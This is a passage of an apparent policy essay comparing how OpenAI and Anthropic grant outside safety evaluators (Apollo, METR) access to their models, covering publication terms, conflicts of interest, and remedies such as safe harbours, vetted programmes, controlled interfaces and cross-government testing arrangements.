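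Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate. It reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection rests on terms that Apollo itself published.

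In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi considers the four organisations good choices and the studies worth doing, but concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That seems the most important omission, because many of the failures before the Hugging Face attack involved people who did not recognise or pass on a warning, and testing a model can't reveal such failures.

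Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI said it fired them over how they had shared information during an outside safety collaboration. They have a personal grievance, but they also have inside knowledge of the subject. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees may now hesitate to speak freely to an assessor.

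Apollo's terms for publication are better than the criticism might suggest. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and list questions it was unable to answer. The terms are weaker on what employees tell Apollo, which it may publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep rumours out of a report, but a company with something to hide could refuse to confirm what its employees said. Apollo may report a refusal, which would at least warn readers.

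The agreements provide far more working time than the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which took about 18 person-days on site. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 person-days. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the earlier investigators, as saying that the AI models his team relied on often gave analyses that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team still corrected OpenAI's public explanation of the attack. Imperfect access can therefore produce important findings, but it gives little assurance about what the team did not see.

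By comparison, Anthropic in October gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues and has given up the right to block their publications. The company can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified.

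These terms address most of the criticisms of OpenAI's programme, and they show that a leading developer considers the security risk acceptable. It is not yet clear whether such access helps evaluators find more faults, because METR has only begun its work there. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

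Money can compromise evaluators who have excellent access. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. An evaluator that might lose a large contract has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody asks it to. Anthropic is discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work, which would remove this pressure but favour the few that can afford it.

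### Which remedies address which restrictions

A safe harbour would help the most people because it covers anyone who tests a public product in good faith. It requires little of a company and reveals nothing about the model's internals. But it gives testers no more access than they already had as customers, so they still can't test a model before release or study a filter on its own.

Vetted programmes can allow much deeper testing, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows. They suit dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, where a company has good reason to know who is asking and why. But the same few organisations may end up examining every model and share blind spots. Companies could reduce this risk by reserving places for newcomers, publishing the reasons for rejections and letting someone outside the company handle appeals.

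A controlled interface, which shows evaluators a model's internals without letting them copy its weights, addresses the fear of theft better than a confidentiality agreement, which only lets the company sue after a leak. But Charnock and colleagues note that some secure systems still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that others are too slow for very large models. An interface also can't stop evaluators from remembering what they saw.

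None of these would have helped when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 or when the White House asked companies to keep models from the UK institute, because a company can't promise access that its government forbids. Governments could agree in advance that allied institutes may test a model in parallel, on machines in the country where the developer is based. Under such an agreement, the UK institute could have repeated its tests on Mythos 5.1 before anyone outside the United States was allowed to use it, while the United States kept control of the model.
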